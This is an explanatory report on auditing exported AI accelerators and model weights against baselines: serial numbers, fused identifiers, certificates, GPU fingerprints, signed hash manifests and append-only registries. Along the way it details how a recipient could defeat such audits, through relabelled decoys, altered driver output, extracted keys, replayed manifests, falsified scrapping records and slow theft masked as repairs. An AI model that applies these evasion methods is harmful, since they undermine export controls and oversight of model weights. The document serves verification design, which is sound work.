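# Verifying AI model weights and hardware after transfer: baseline registries, serial numbers and hashes

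## What changes hands, what is recorded and what an audit must show

Verification after transfer means comparing what the recipient holds with a baseline, a record made at or before the transfer of what the provider handed over and in what state. In AI, the goods are mostly the specialised chips that train and run models, and the models themselves, which are very large files. For example, a chip designer's servers may go to a data centre abroad under an export licence that names the site and the user, or an AI company may install its model on machines in a customer's building or on another government's machines. In both cases, physical control passes from the provider to the recipient. The auditor who later checks the goods against the baseline may be the provider itself, a government or an independent firm.

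The auditor is looking for diversion or tampering. Diversion means moving or passing on the goods, or copies of them, to a place, person or use that the terms forbid. Tampering means altering them without authority. An audit can achieve little without a baseline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are on site only if they have a record of which chips belong there. Its one exception is that an inspector who knows only that a site should house a very large number of chips will still notice a building that could not hold them.

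The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out many of a model's multiplications at the same time. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after their first use). A server may change hands several times on its way to a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald report that some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, who usually sell to a scattered network of smaller resellers. A chip can leave the licensed route at any of these points or after it arrives.

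A model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that training produced. Together with the model's code they determine what the model does, and anyone who has both can run it without the provider's help. The openly released Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes of files, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion parameters and took up 1.03 terabytes, according to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Files of that size fit on a portable disk, and running such a model does not necessarily require a data centre. NVIDIA's technical notes, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, describe a 675-billion-parameter model that customers can run on a single server on their own premises if they store the weights at reduced precision.

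### Serial numbers, registries, hashes and signatures

An accelerator's serial number appears on a sticker on the board, in print and as a bar code, and software on the running machine can also read it, according to instructions that NVIDIA (2023) issued to customers. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs, lists a second identifier, the UUID, which does not appear on any label. Someone reading stickers and someone running commands can therefore record different numbers for the same chip, so a useful baseline links each serial number to its UUID.

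A serial number becomes evidence of diversion only when somebody keeps a registry of each item's identifier, holder, location and changes of custody. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed an international registry for AI chips, in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger open to audit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have it log serial numbers, past owners, declared use and movements across borders. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest holder on record is responsible for a chip that goes astray, which gives every firm in the chain of custody a reason to record its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the arrangement to the accounting that states keep of nuclear material, and rates it feasible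 in the near term. The registry remains a proposal, and Avellar and Grunewald still describe a central one as something that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers these export controls, could set up.

Files have no serial number stickers, so an auditor checks them by hash, a short value of fixed length that a program computes from the whole content of a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 32 bytes for a file of any size, and in practice changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) sets out the check in three formulas. The provider computes *d = H(A)* from the original file *A*. The auditor computes *d′ = H(A′)* from the file *A′* found at the recipient's site. If *d′ ≠ d*, the two files differ; if the values match, the auditor can treat the files as identical.

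*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this check on weights in transit while training a model on computers spread around the world. Each machine that downloaded new weights computed their SHA-256 hash, compared it with the value from the machines that had done the training, and discarded any set that did not match. Operators of the downloading machines risked a penalty for working with wrong weights, so they had a strong incentive to run the check honestly. A recipient that has altered or sold the weights has an incentive to run the same check dishonestly.

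A matching hash also does not show who wrote the record. As Dhekne points out, someone who can replace both a file and the hash stored beside it can make the new pair match. Digital signatures address this. The provider computes a signature from the record and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the provider publishes, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. A signed list of a model's files and their hashes is called a manifest. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a design of this type that also works on clusters cut off from the internet, as a government's may well be. On such a cluster, the site chooses which keys to trust. That is sensible for an operator protecting its own machines, but an auditor should not rely on the operator's choice of keys when the operator is being audited.

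### Four questions for an audit

"Has the recipient kept what it received?" is really several questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others untouched.

The auditor first checks whether the item is the one the provider transferred. For an accelerator, the auditor compares its identifiers with the baseline. For weights, the auditor compares hashes.

Integrity means that the item is unaltered. A genuine accelerator with the right serial number can still run altered firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft internet standard for checking network equipment, explains that a report on a device's state is of little use unless one knows which device it came from, and that knowing which device it is does not show that its configuration is sound. For model weights, one hash comparison checks both identity and integrity,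 but a mismatch does not show whether a single bit has flipped or the the file contains an entirely different model.

A completeness check establishes whether every item on the provider's list is still present, and it covers nothing outside that list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the computing that a state has declared from establishing that it has no undeclared computing, and treats the second as a separate task. An audit against a baseline is a check of the first kind. If the recipient bought another thousand accelerators elsewhere and kept them in another town, every item on the provider's list could still be present and correct.

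Exclusivity is the hardest of the four: does the item exist, or run, only here? On this question chips and weights part company.

### A missing chip and a copied file

An accelerator can be in only one place at a time, so an auditor who has established that a particular genuine chip sits in a particular rack also knows that it is not at work in another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on this when it proposes that officers visit data centres, where they could detect a rerouted chip because its actual location no longer matches the declared inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies on the same fact in the general approach it recommends for chips, which is to locate them all at one point in time and then make sure that they remain under watch.

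A recipient who has sold chips must hide that they are missing, for instance with the non-working replicas and false labels that US prosecutors described in a 2026 case against three men affiliated with Super Micro. The labels are easy to duplicate, unlike the chips themselves. A chip's presence also doesn't show who is using it, since a prohibited customer can rent time on it over a network.

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place and unaltered, so their hashes stay the same. Suppose an employee of the recipient sends the whole set to another company on a Sunday night, which takes about 15 minutes per terabyte over a 10-gigabit link. On Monday the auditor finds all the right files, unaltered. The first three questions all get accurate and reassuring answers, even though the weights have been diverted. Any evidence lies with the copy or in the traces of the copying. The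 same problem arises at the end of a contract. A recipient who returns an accelerator no longer has it, but one who deletes the weights in front of a witness may still have another copy.

This is why proposals for confining weights focus on guarding them rather than comparing them with a baseline. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre afterwards. These measures demand much more of a recipient than an annual inventory does.

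### The running example and its baseline

Suppose that a provider exports 256 servers with 8 accelerators each, 2,048 accelerators in all, and installs on them 1 TiB of model weights (a tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes), divided into 128 files of 8 GiB. The recipient owns the building, employs the technicians and guards, and runs the network. Both the cluster size and the size of the weights are plausible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA accelerators with 8 to a server, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the weights of Kimi K2 are slightly smaller than 1 TiB.

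The baseline for this transfer would contain roughly the following.

| Entry | Quantity | What the auditor later sets against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis serial number, model and rack position of each server | 256 | Labels and positions on the floor |
| Printed serial number of each accelerator, with the UUID that software reads from it | 2,048 | Labels, and readings from the running chip |
| Firmware versions, with the hash that each approved version should produce (its reference value) | One set per type of device | The firmware on the devices |
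| Manifest of the weights: name, size and SHA-256 hash of each file, with the provider's signature | 128 lines | Hashes computed afresh from the recipient's files |
| Hashes of the model's code and versions of the software around it | One list | The installed software |
| Licensed address, named user and permitted use | One per licence | Site, customer records and logs |
| Dated receipt with photographs and both parties' signatures | One | Any later dispute about what arrived |

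The record needs both identifiers for each accelerator because, as NVIDIA warns, several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, so counting by serial number alone could give too low a total. It also needs to include the software because an unchanged weight file can behave differently when the programs around it change. Dhekne built Modelstamp, a small software library, to catch this problem.

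Recording the weights takes much less work than recording the accelerators. The weights' 128 hashes take up only 4,096 bytes. In Dhekne's benchmark, checking a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds, and at that speed the full set of weights would take just under an hour. For the accelerators, someone must collect 2,048 pairs of identifiers, preferably from the hardware rather than the invoice.

### When a baseline can support a finding

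A later check cannot reveal anything that was already wrong when the record was made. If someone planted a hidden fault in the weights before the provider hashed them, the files will still match the recorded hash every time they are checked. Dhekne states that the method assumes the model and its record are trustworthy at the moment of recording. Hardware has a similar problem, since a machine that leaves the factory in good order may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it arrives. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a process in which the maker creates a verifiable record that binds a machine's serial number, components and firmware to its hardware. The buyer checks the machine against this record on arrival and again during use. The check on arrival matters most to an auditor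 because it can catch a swap in transit before anyone enters the wrong machine in the baseline.

Existing government records are a poor substitute. Avellar and Grunewald note that the licence applications and export filings held by the US bureau give quantities and end users, but these records add up shipments over time and do not show what is at a site now. Even a perfect list goes out of date as hardware wears out and is replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs, which found that operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the recipient in the example would replace about nine accelerators a year. An auditor who found eighteen of the listed chips gone after two years could not tell theft from maintenance without a record of the replacements.

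The baseline must also have been kept where the recipient could not change, delete or replace it. A signature exposes edits to a manifest, but it does not stop a recipient from deleting the manifest or replacing it with an older one that has a genuine signature. Dhekne's tests included this kind of replacement, known as replay, and it succeeded. Forgery also succeeded under a scheme in which the party that writes the record and the party that checks it share one secret key, because anyone who can check a record can also fabricate one. The auditor should therefore hold its own dated copy, signed with a key that the recipient has never had.

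If only the provider keeps a copy of the list, a recipient accused of losing forty accelerators can reply that the provider never delivered them, or added their serial numbers afterwards. This is why the table includes a receipt. If both parties sign the same list on the day of the handover and each keeps a copy, neither can rewrite it alone.

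## Identifying a chip: labels, fused identifiers, keys and physical variation

Both parties sign a list of numbers at the handover, and each number belongs to one piece of equipment. An AI server contains several pieces that people can separate. The die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The manufacturer seals it in a package with its memory and solders the package to a board. The server builder then mounts several boards in a chassis, the metal case that most people would call the server. Each number stays with the piece it is on, even when somebody pulls a board out of the chassis or unsolders a package from a board.

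An auditor needs to know which piece of hardware an identifier names and how hard it would be to make another piece pass for it. Printed labels are the easiest to copy, followed by the serial number that software reports, a number in the silicon's fuses, and a private key that the manufacturer has certified. A fingerprint measured from tiny differences between chips should be the hardest to copy, but it has been tested the least.

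### Labels and reported serial numbers

On a plug-in card, the serial number sticker is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket, and NVIDIA says its position varies on other models. The sticker identifies the board, while a separate label on the chassis identifies the server. A recipient can copy either label with a label printer, or peel off a genuine one and stick it on something else.

In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer tried to judge from the outside whether H100 cards were genuine. The buyer's doubts included the device ID, a code that identifies the model rather than the individual card, and a "warranty void" sticker over one screw on each card, which the buyer did not expect on a factory-sealed product. The cards otherwise looked fine. The reply did not address the stickers and recommended a cryptographic check of the chip itself.

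Software can read the board's serial number through the graphics driver, using the nvidia-smi tool, or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that technicians use for remote maintenance. Dell, HPE and Lenovo list GPU serial numbers on their controllers' web pages, but NVIDIA cautions that some servers have no controller and that some controllers cannot list GPUs. Some controllers also support Redfish, a standard interface that returns separate records for the shared baseboard and each GPU module, with part number, serial number and production date. The chassis serial number is blank in NVIDIA's sample output, so an auditor may have to read it from the label.

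NVIDIA's manual describes both the serial number and the UUID as immutable. However, the auditor reads them through the driver or the management controller, both of which the recipient administers. A dishonest recipient with a competent programmer can alter the software that displays the numbers, without a laboratory or any change to the hardware.

### A number in the fuses

A chip's fuses are microscopic links that the factory can blow but nobody can restore, so a pattern of blown and intact links stores a number permanently. Naci Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the industry standard for such numbers, the Electronic Chip ID (ECID). It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc from which the factory cuts many dies) and the die's coordinates on that wafer. The factory blows the fuses while it tests the wafer,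 before anyone packages the die, so an ECID identifies the die rather than the finished package. Some recent accelerators contain more than one die. NVIDIA's B200 joins two in a single package, so a record organized by die would presumably need two entries for each GPU.

An inspector reads the number through a test port known as JTAG, using four or five pins on the board and a standard adapter, without opening the package. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA disables JTAG while a GPU runs in confidential mode, which encrypts a customer's data during use. An inspector would have to take the GPU out of that mode first. Cankaya is also describing chips in general, and cites no NVIDIA document confirming that outsiders can read an ECID from NVIDIA's accelerators.

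Changing the fused number to a chosen value is very hard. Blowing more fuses would only corrupt it, so an attacker would have to remove the package with acid, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam (an instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale), and repackage the chip convincingly. Cankaya expects that a laboratory could find traces of the acid, but he has found no published work that demonstrates this for tampering.

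An ECID is not secret, though, so anyone who has read it from the real chip could build a decoy board whose test pins return the same number. The fuses protect the number from alteration but don't prevent this kind of copying. An inspector who reads an ECID still needs some assurance that the pins connect to a genuine die.

Legitimate repairs after the sale can also change a chip's fuses. NVIDIA repairs faulty memory on some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) by blowing more fuses to permanently disable the bad memory channel. This changes the hardware measurements the GPU reports, and NVIDIA warns that a sound GPU may then fail a check. An auditor needs a record of these repairs to distinguish a repaired chip from one that has been tampered with.

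### A private key and its certificate

A private key solves the imitation problem because the chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. The auditor sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on the H100 from NVIDIA's patents, its open driver code and their own experiments. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses, and only one small security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA states that it also fuses a private signing key into its newer Blackwell GPUs and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host machine. The key is in the GPU's silicon, so moving the package to another board moves the key too.

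A valid signature shows only that the signer had a particular key. To connect the key to a genuine GPU, NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its devices. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, in which each authenticates the next. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the model, the authority that provisions devices, the individual GPU, and the key with which that GPU signs its reports. The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the rest. Since a recipient could have altered the driver, the verifying software discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

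To copy this identity, an attacker must extract the key from the chip. According to NVIDIA's white paper, confidential mode does not defend against "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues also exclude from their analysis attacks that open the package and probe inside it, which they consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. Tee and Happel (2026) take the danger more seriously in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They point out that researchers have used ion beams and laser microscopes to extract secrets from other chips, but they cite no case of anyone extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

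The difficulty of extracting a key gives real protection against a smuggler, who would have to repeat the work for every chip because each has a different key. It gives less protection against a state with a good laboratory. An extracted key could be copied into a decoy, which would produce valid signatures while the real GPU worked somewhere else.

### What the factories already record

To issue a certificate for each device, someone at the factory has to handle that device's public key. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its network switch trays, provisioning authorities at each manufacturing facility certify device identities directly. The GPU certificates that Gu and colleagues examined also come from an NVIDIA provisioning authority. NVIDIA is therefore well placed to list the identities of the accelerators it has made, though it may not keep such a list in a form an auditor could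 use.

TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that produces most advanced AI chips. Cankaya claims that it holds a record of every AI chip it made. He writes "most definitely" in his title but "in all likelihood" in the text. He infers this from the age of the ECID standard and from a foundry's need to trace defects, and he cites no statement by TSMC. The inference is reasonable, but nobody should design an audit around this record until TSMC confirms that it exists and says how far back it goes.

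Cankaya wants TSMC to commit to the record publicly without disclosing it. TSMC would hash each chip's entry, then hash those hashes together in pairs, and repeat until a single value remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and altering any entry changes the final value. TSMC would publish a new final value whenever it added a batch of chips. If an insider later deleted the entries for some smuggled chips, the database would no longer match the published value. Cankaya's worry about insiders has some basis, since Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. He also argues for starting early, because people will trust a value published before any dispute more than one published under political pressure.

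The commitment would preserve TSMC's record as written, including any omissions. Cankaya considers secret production before the first commitment a contrived worry. A more ordinary problem is that the foundry's record covers dies while the auditor's list covers boards and servers, so someone later in the supply chain must record which die went into which package and onto which board. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each firm signs the ECID when it passes the chip on.

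### A fingerprint that nobody programmed

All H200s share one design, but manufacturing leaves slight differences between them. Tee and Happel set out to identify GPUs by those differences. This approach would leave an attacker with no key to extract.

Their program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The value each unit reads shows its place in the finishing order, which varies from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into a long list of numbers, which serves as the fingerprint. Hohentanner and colleagues had fingerprinted GPUs in a similar way in 2025.

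If a chip's fingerprint were fixed, the recipient could save it, move the chip and send the saved copy at every later check. Tee and Happel's program therefore takes a seed, an arbitrary number that determines which thread of each multiprocessor joins each round and how long it waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint on the same GPU. In the registration phase, before the sale, the provider runs the program on every GPU with many seeds and stores the results. In the verification phase, the auditor sends a seed that it has not used before and compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones.

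The experiment used 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. Tee and Happel ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated 8 runs as registered and held back 2 for verification, then averaged the results over the possible ways of splitting the runs. They measured the distance between two fingerprints *x* and *y* as *d(x, y) = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|*, the sum of the absolute differences at each position, and attributed each held-back run to the GPU with the closest registered fingerprint.

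| Verification method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two runs, using the closer match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The second run helps because a GPU occasionally produces a fingerprint far from its usual one but seldom does so twice in a row. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct, as the scheme requires.

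These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than an audit. Every GPU in it was already registered, and the method always picks the nearest registered GPU, so it could not reject an unregistered one. To detect a substituted chip, an auditor needs a cut-off distance beyond which the method reports no match, and the error rates at that cut-off. The test was also small, with 24 GPUs forming 276 pairs that might resemble each other, while the example's 2,048 GPUs form about 2.1 million. Tee and Happel expect that a larger population would need more runs at both registration and verification.

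Tee and Happel have not tested whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport, power cycling or temperature changes. An exported chip goes through most of these before its first audit, because the provider registers it in one building, switches it off and ships it, and the recipient installs it under different cooling. If the fingerprint drifts, an honest recipient fails the audit. Tee and Happel suggest correcting for the drift or registering each chip under a range of conditions.

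The scheme fails if a recipient can compute the right fingerprint by simulating the chip. It weakens if the recipient can run the program faster than expected, because the time saved could hide a longer distance to the chip. Nobody has yet tried to attack the method. Tee and Happel also have no theoretical argument that simulation is hard, because NVIDIA does not publish how its chips work inside and they had to develop the method by trial and error. They propose building many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an adversary who has broken the known ones can't be sure of passing the next test. The provider would have to run the secret programs on every chip before handing it over, so that the auditor has reference answers to check against.

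### Maps of memory delay

A different kind of fingerprint comes from the time each multiprocessor takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured these delays and arranged them as a map. On one RTX 5090, the map barely changed during six hours at full load, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles per multiprocessor. That is better evidence of stability under load than Tee and Happel provide.

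Alpay and Alpay's evidence for telling chips apart is much weaker. Their identity test enrolled only two chips, the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different multiprocessor counts and cache sizes. A classifier assigned each multiprocessor's measurements to the right chip 100% of the time, but it may have learned to recognise the product rather than the individual chip. They acknowledge this and leave distinguishing chips of the same model to earlier research. An auditor is mainly worried about one H200 being substituted for another, which Tee and Happel tested.

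A companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), partly fills the gap by comparing two L40s. Their average delays were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps correlated at only 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. Alpay and Başaran caution that two chips cannot describe a population. They also suspect that the map partly reflects which two of the die's 144 multiprocessors NVIDIA switched off. There are only 10,296 possible pairs, so if that choice were the whole cause and every pair equally likely, a group of about 120 chips would have an even chance of containing two with the same map.

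They also found that a model trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual multiprocessors was right only 8.5% of the time once the chip was busy, even though the average delay for each multiprocessor stayed steady through an hour of full load. Retraining under load restored accuracy to 91.4%. Anyone who registers a map should therefore record what the chip was doing at the time. The method also uses no seed, and the map is supposed to come out the same at every check, so a recipient who controls the software could save it once and return the saved copy.

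Some measurements cannot identify an individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic, which are characteristic of the GPU model and the same in every GPU of that model. These errors can reveal that a cheaper accelerator has replaced an H200, but not that another H200 has.

### What the example's baseline should hold

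The example's baseline already lists the chassis serial numbers and each accelerator's serial number and UUID. It should also show which server each accelerator is in, and its position in that server. On platforms that support it, nvidia-smi reports the chassis serial number, slot and module number alongside each GPU's own identifiers, so one reading can link them. The baseline should also include the certificate of each accelerator's identity key, 2,048 in all. The certificates contain no secrets, take up little space, and let an auditor demand a signature from a particular GPU rather than accept one from any genuine GPU. If the manufacturer will supply the fused identifiers, the baseline should include them too.

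Fingerprints are still experimental, but the provider has to decide whether to register them while it still controls the chips, since a fingerprint taken later might come from a substitute. A weekly check over five years would use 260 seeds. At 8 runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, registration would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes per GPU, and the provider could register many GPUs at once. That makes fingerprints practical as an addition to the certificates, but it is too early to rely on them as a replacement.

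Each kind of removal leaves different identifiers behind:

| What the recipient removes | Chassis serial number | Board serial number | Fused identifier and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole server | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| One accelerator board | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| The GPU package, leaving its board | Still there | Still there | Gone |

The middle row is the easiest to overlook, because changing a board is ordinary maintenance. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions for finding a failed card in a ten-GPU server rely on the card's own serial number or UUID, because the server's number doesn't identify individual cards. If the recipient replaces one working accelerator in each of the 256 servers with a broken one of the same model, it has 256 accelerators to sell, an eighth of the shipment. An auditor who checks chassis serial numbers will still find all 256 servers present.

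## The hardware registry: entries, updates and legal basis

The list both parties sign at the handover soon goes out of date because technicians replace faulty boards and the recipient moves servers or sells them to licensed buyers. A registry keeps the list current by adding an entry whenever an accelerator's location, owner or condition changes. The proposed international registry does not exist yet, so the entries and signatures below show how it would work for the example's 2,048 accelerators.

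### One accelerator from sale to scrap

Take accelerator 417, which sits in the first slot of server 53.

| Field | What the entry for accelerator 417 contains |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Board serial number, UUID, certificate of the identity key, and the fused identifier if the manufacturer supplies it |
| Holder | Legal name of the recipient and of its ultimate parent company |
| Site | Street address of the data centre, kept apart from the billing address |
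| Position | Hall, rack, chassis serial number and slot |
| Authorisation | Licence number, or the exemption that applied, with the permitted use |
| Status | In service, spare, under repair, returned, resold or scrapped |
| Dates | The day of the event, and the day the registry received the entry |
| Signatures | The writer's and the countersigner's |

The billing address needs its own field because chips are often billed to one country and installed in another. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* on the news aggregator Head Topics. The same article reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales, but that only 1% of the chips were in use there.

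Every later event adds an entry and leaves the earlier ones in place.

| Event | Who writes it | Who countersigns | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and export | Provider | Recipient, on delivery | Licence, transport documents, receipt listing serial numbers |
| Installation | Recipient | Provider's engineer or the auditor | Identifiers read from the running chip, with its slot |
| Repair on site | Repair firm | Recipient | Work order, with readings from before and after |
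| Replacement | Manufacturer's service department | Recipient | Identifiers of both boards, and a receipt for the returned one |
| Resale | Recipient | Buyer | New authorisation and new address |
| Scrapping | Recycler | Auditor or manufacturer | Identifier read before destruction, photographs, the remains |

Whoever countersigns a registry entry should be someone who would lose if it were false. In a resale, the buyer meets this condition if the law holds the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, as one registry proposal recommends. The seller then wants the buyer's signature, and the buyer will not sign for chips that never arrived. When a recipient scraps a chip, it wants the chip off its account and the recycler wants to be paid. Neither has a reason to oppose a false entry, so an outsider has to countersign.

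### The repair nobody wrote down

Suppose accelerator 417 fails in March. A technician fits a spare, returns the faulty board under warranty and forgets to record the swap. In October the auditor finds an unlisted board in server 53 and no trace of 417. The auditor would find the same thing if the recipient had sold 417 and replaced it with a broken board bought second-hand.

The manufacturer's service records can distinguish the two cases. If its service department received board 417 in March and shipped the spare, the recipient has only kept poor records. If neither board passed through the department, the recipient has much more to explain. The manufacturer should therefore write the replacement entry, and spares should have their own entries before they are needed. Repairs that move a GPU package to a new board also need an entry to link the new serial number to the old key.

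A false scrapping record can hide a diversion. The recipient sells accelerator 417, obtains a certificate of destruction from a recycler willing to falsify one, and marks the accelerator as scrapped. From then on, no auditor will look for it. Requiring the chip to sign a challenge before it is shredded is only a partial safeguard, because a chip that has really failed may be unable to sign, and a dishonest recipient will claim that 417 had failed. Returning dead boards to the manufacturer is safer, since its engineers can examine the package and perhaps read the fused number.

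The manufacturer can also revoke the certificate of every scrapped chip. A smuggled chip would still run on a machine that doesn't check certificates. However, if a chip listed as scrapped later produces a valid signature, either the scrapping record is false or somebody has extracted the chip's key.

### How many replacements to expect

At the rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the recipient should expect about 9.2 replacements a year (2,048 × 0.0045), or about 46 over five years. If boards fail independently, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and will fall between 4 and 15 in about 95% of years. A year with 14 replacements therefore needs no special explanation. A recipient who took one board from each server would remove 256 boards, which is nearly 28 years of normal replacements, and could not plausibly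 log them all at once as routine maintenance.

Slow theft is harder to detect. A recipient with 9 real failures could report 15 and sell the 6 working accelerators. One such year would look like bad luck, but five in a row would give 75 replacements against an expected 46. If the true failure rate were 0.45%, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

That condition matters because the rate comes from a fleet of only 1,056 GPUs, in which 0.45% is fewer than five a year. If the rate came from a single year in which operators replaced five, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.15% and 1.1%, or 3 to 23 replacements a year in the example. Heat, a bad production batch or a newer design could also change it. An auditor should treat an unusual number as a reason to ask for the returned boards, and should not accuse anyone based on the arithmetic alone. A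 registry covering many sites would allow a much better comparison, with the replacement rate for the same accelerator model at other operators' sites.

### Reconciling the entries with the floor

Before going to the site, the auditor works out what should be there:

*expected on site = opening stock + arrivals − returns − resales − scrappings.*

Suppose over two years the recipient returns 18 faulty boards, receives 18 replacements and resells one server of 8 accelerators under a new licence. The expected count from the registry is then 2,048 − 18 + 18 − 8 = 2,040 accelerators.

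Even if the auditor counts 2,040 accelerators, matching the registry's total, some identifiers may differ. The auditor might match 2,034 of them and find six listed accelerators missing, with six unlisted ones in their slots. This could be the result of repairs that someone forgot to record, or of substitutions. The auditor has to resolve each of the twelve discrepancies separately, because cancelling the missing accelerators against the unlisted ones would erase the evidence. The count should also include spare accelerators. Otherwise, a recipient could claim that any missing accelerator is a spare and any unlisted one is a replacement.

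### Why the recipient must not be able to rewrite the log

A recipient that had sold 37 accelerators over four years could hide the sales if it were free to edit the registry. When it learned of an upcoming inspection, it would add 37 scrapping entries backdated across those four years. The total would almost exactly match the expected scrapping rate.

An append-only log prevents this. Anyone with permission can add an entry, but nobody can change or remove an old one without the change being evident. The usual construction chains the entries together by hash. If *eₙ* is the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function, the log computes

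*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),*

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on the whole history before it. If somebody alters entry 30 in a log of 100, every value from *h₃₀* to *h₁₀₀* changes.

The recipient's computer could recalculate all of those values in well under a second, so the chain gives no protection while the recipient holds the only copy. Once the auditor has received *h₁₀₀*, it will notice if the recipient rewrites the history up to that point, because the rewritten entries will produce a different value. The recipient can still rewrite whatever it added after the auditor last took a copy, which is a good reason to send the newest value with every entry. The registry itself should also stamp each entry with the date of receipt. If a recipient claims in October that it scrapped an accelerator in March, the stamp will show that the claim arrived in October.

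Clerks will make honest mistakes when typing serial numbers, so an append-only log must allow corrections. The clerk adds a correction that refers to the mistaken entry, and both remain visible. An auditor can then ask about a cluster of corrections made in the week before an inspection.

Whoever runs the log could also keep two versions, each internally consistent, and show one to the recipient and the other to the auditor. The two parties can catch this by comparing their latest hash values directly. None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. If someone bribes a countersigner to approve a false scrapping record, the record will pass these checks and stay in the log permanently, though the log will also show who signed it.

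### Chips sold before the registry

A registry that opens next year will start without entries for the many accelerators that companies around the world already own. This is a problem even at a single site. If the recipient already had 500 older accelerators in the building, an auditor who finds an unlisted board cannot tell whether it is one of those, one smuggled in from elsewhere or a substitute for one of the 2,048. The provider should therefore have the recipient declare everything on the premises at the handover, including equipment the provider did not supply.

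Scher and Thiergart recommend locating all the chips at one point in time and then monitoring them, which would require registration on the scale of a census. Holders would declare the identifiers of the chips they own, and the registry would compare these declarations with manufacturers' production and sales records.

Subtracting the number of declared chips from the number manufactured would show how many are undeclared, but not where they are or which were smuggled, scrapped or held by owners who ignored the census. The census could also expose double claims. If two companies declare the same identifier, the registry can ask each for a signature from that chip's key, and normally only one will be able to provide it.

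Owners of diverted chips have a strong incentive not to declare them, and a legal duty to do so would not change that by itself. Manufacturers could limit warranty service and software updates to declared chips, which would put some pressure on a company running thousands of accelerators but very little on a smuggler who never expected support.

### What exporters record now

US exporters already file a shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System before it leaves, and the system returns a transaction number as proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see these filings. But the filings record only what was shipped. If the example's provider sends 1,024 accelerators in spring and 1,024 in autumn, the government's total will be 2,048 no matter how many the recipient later sells.

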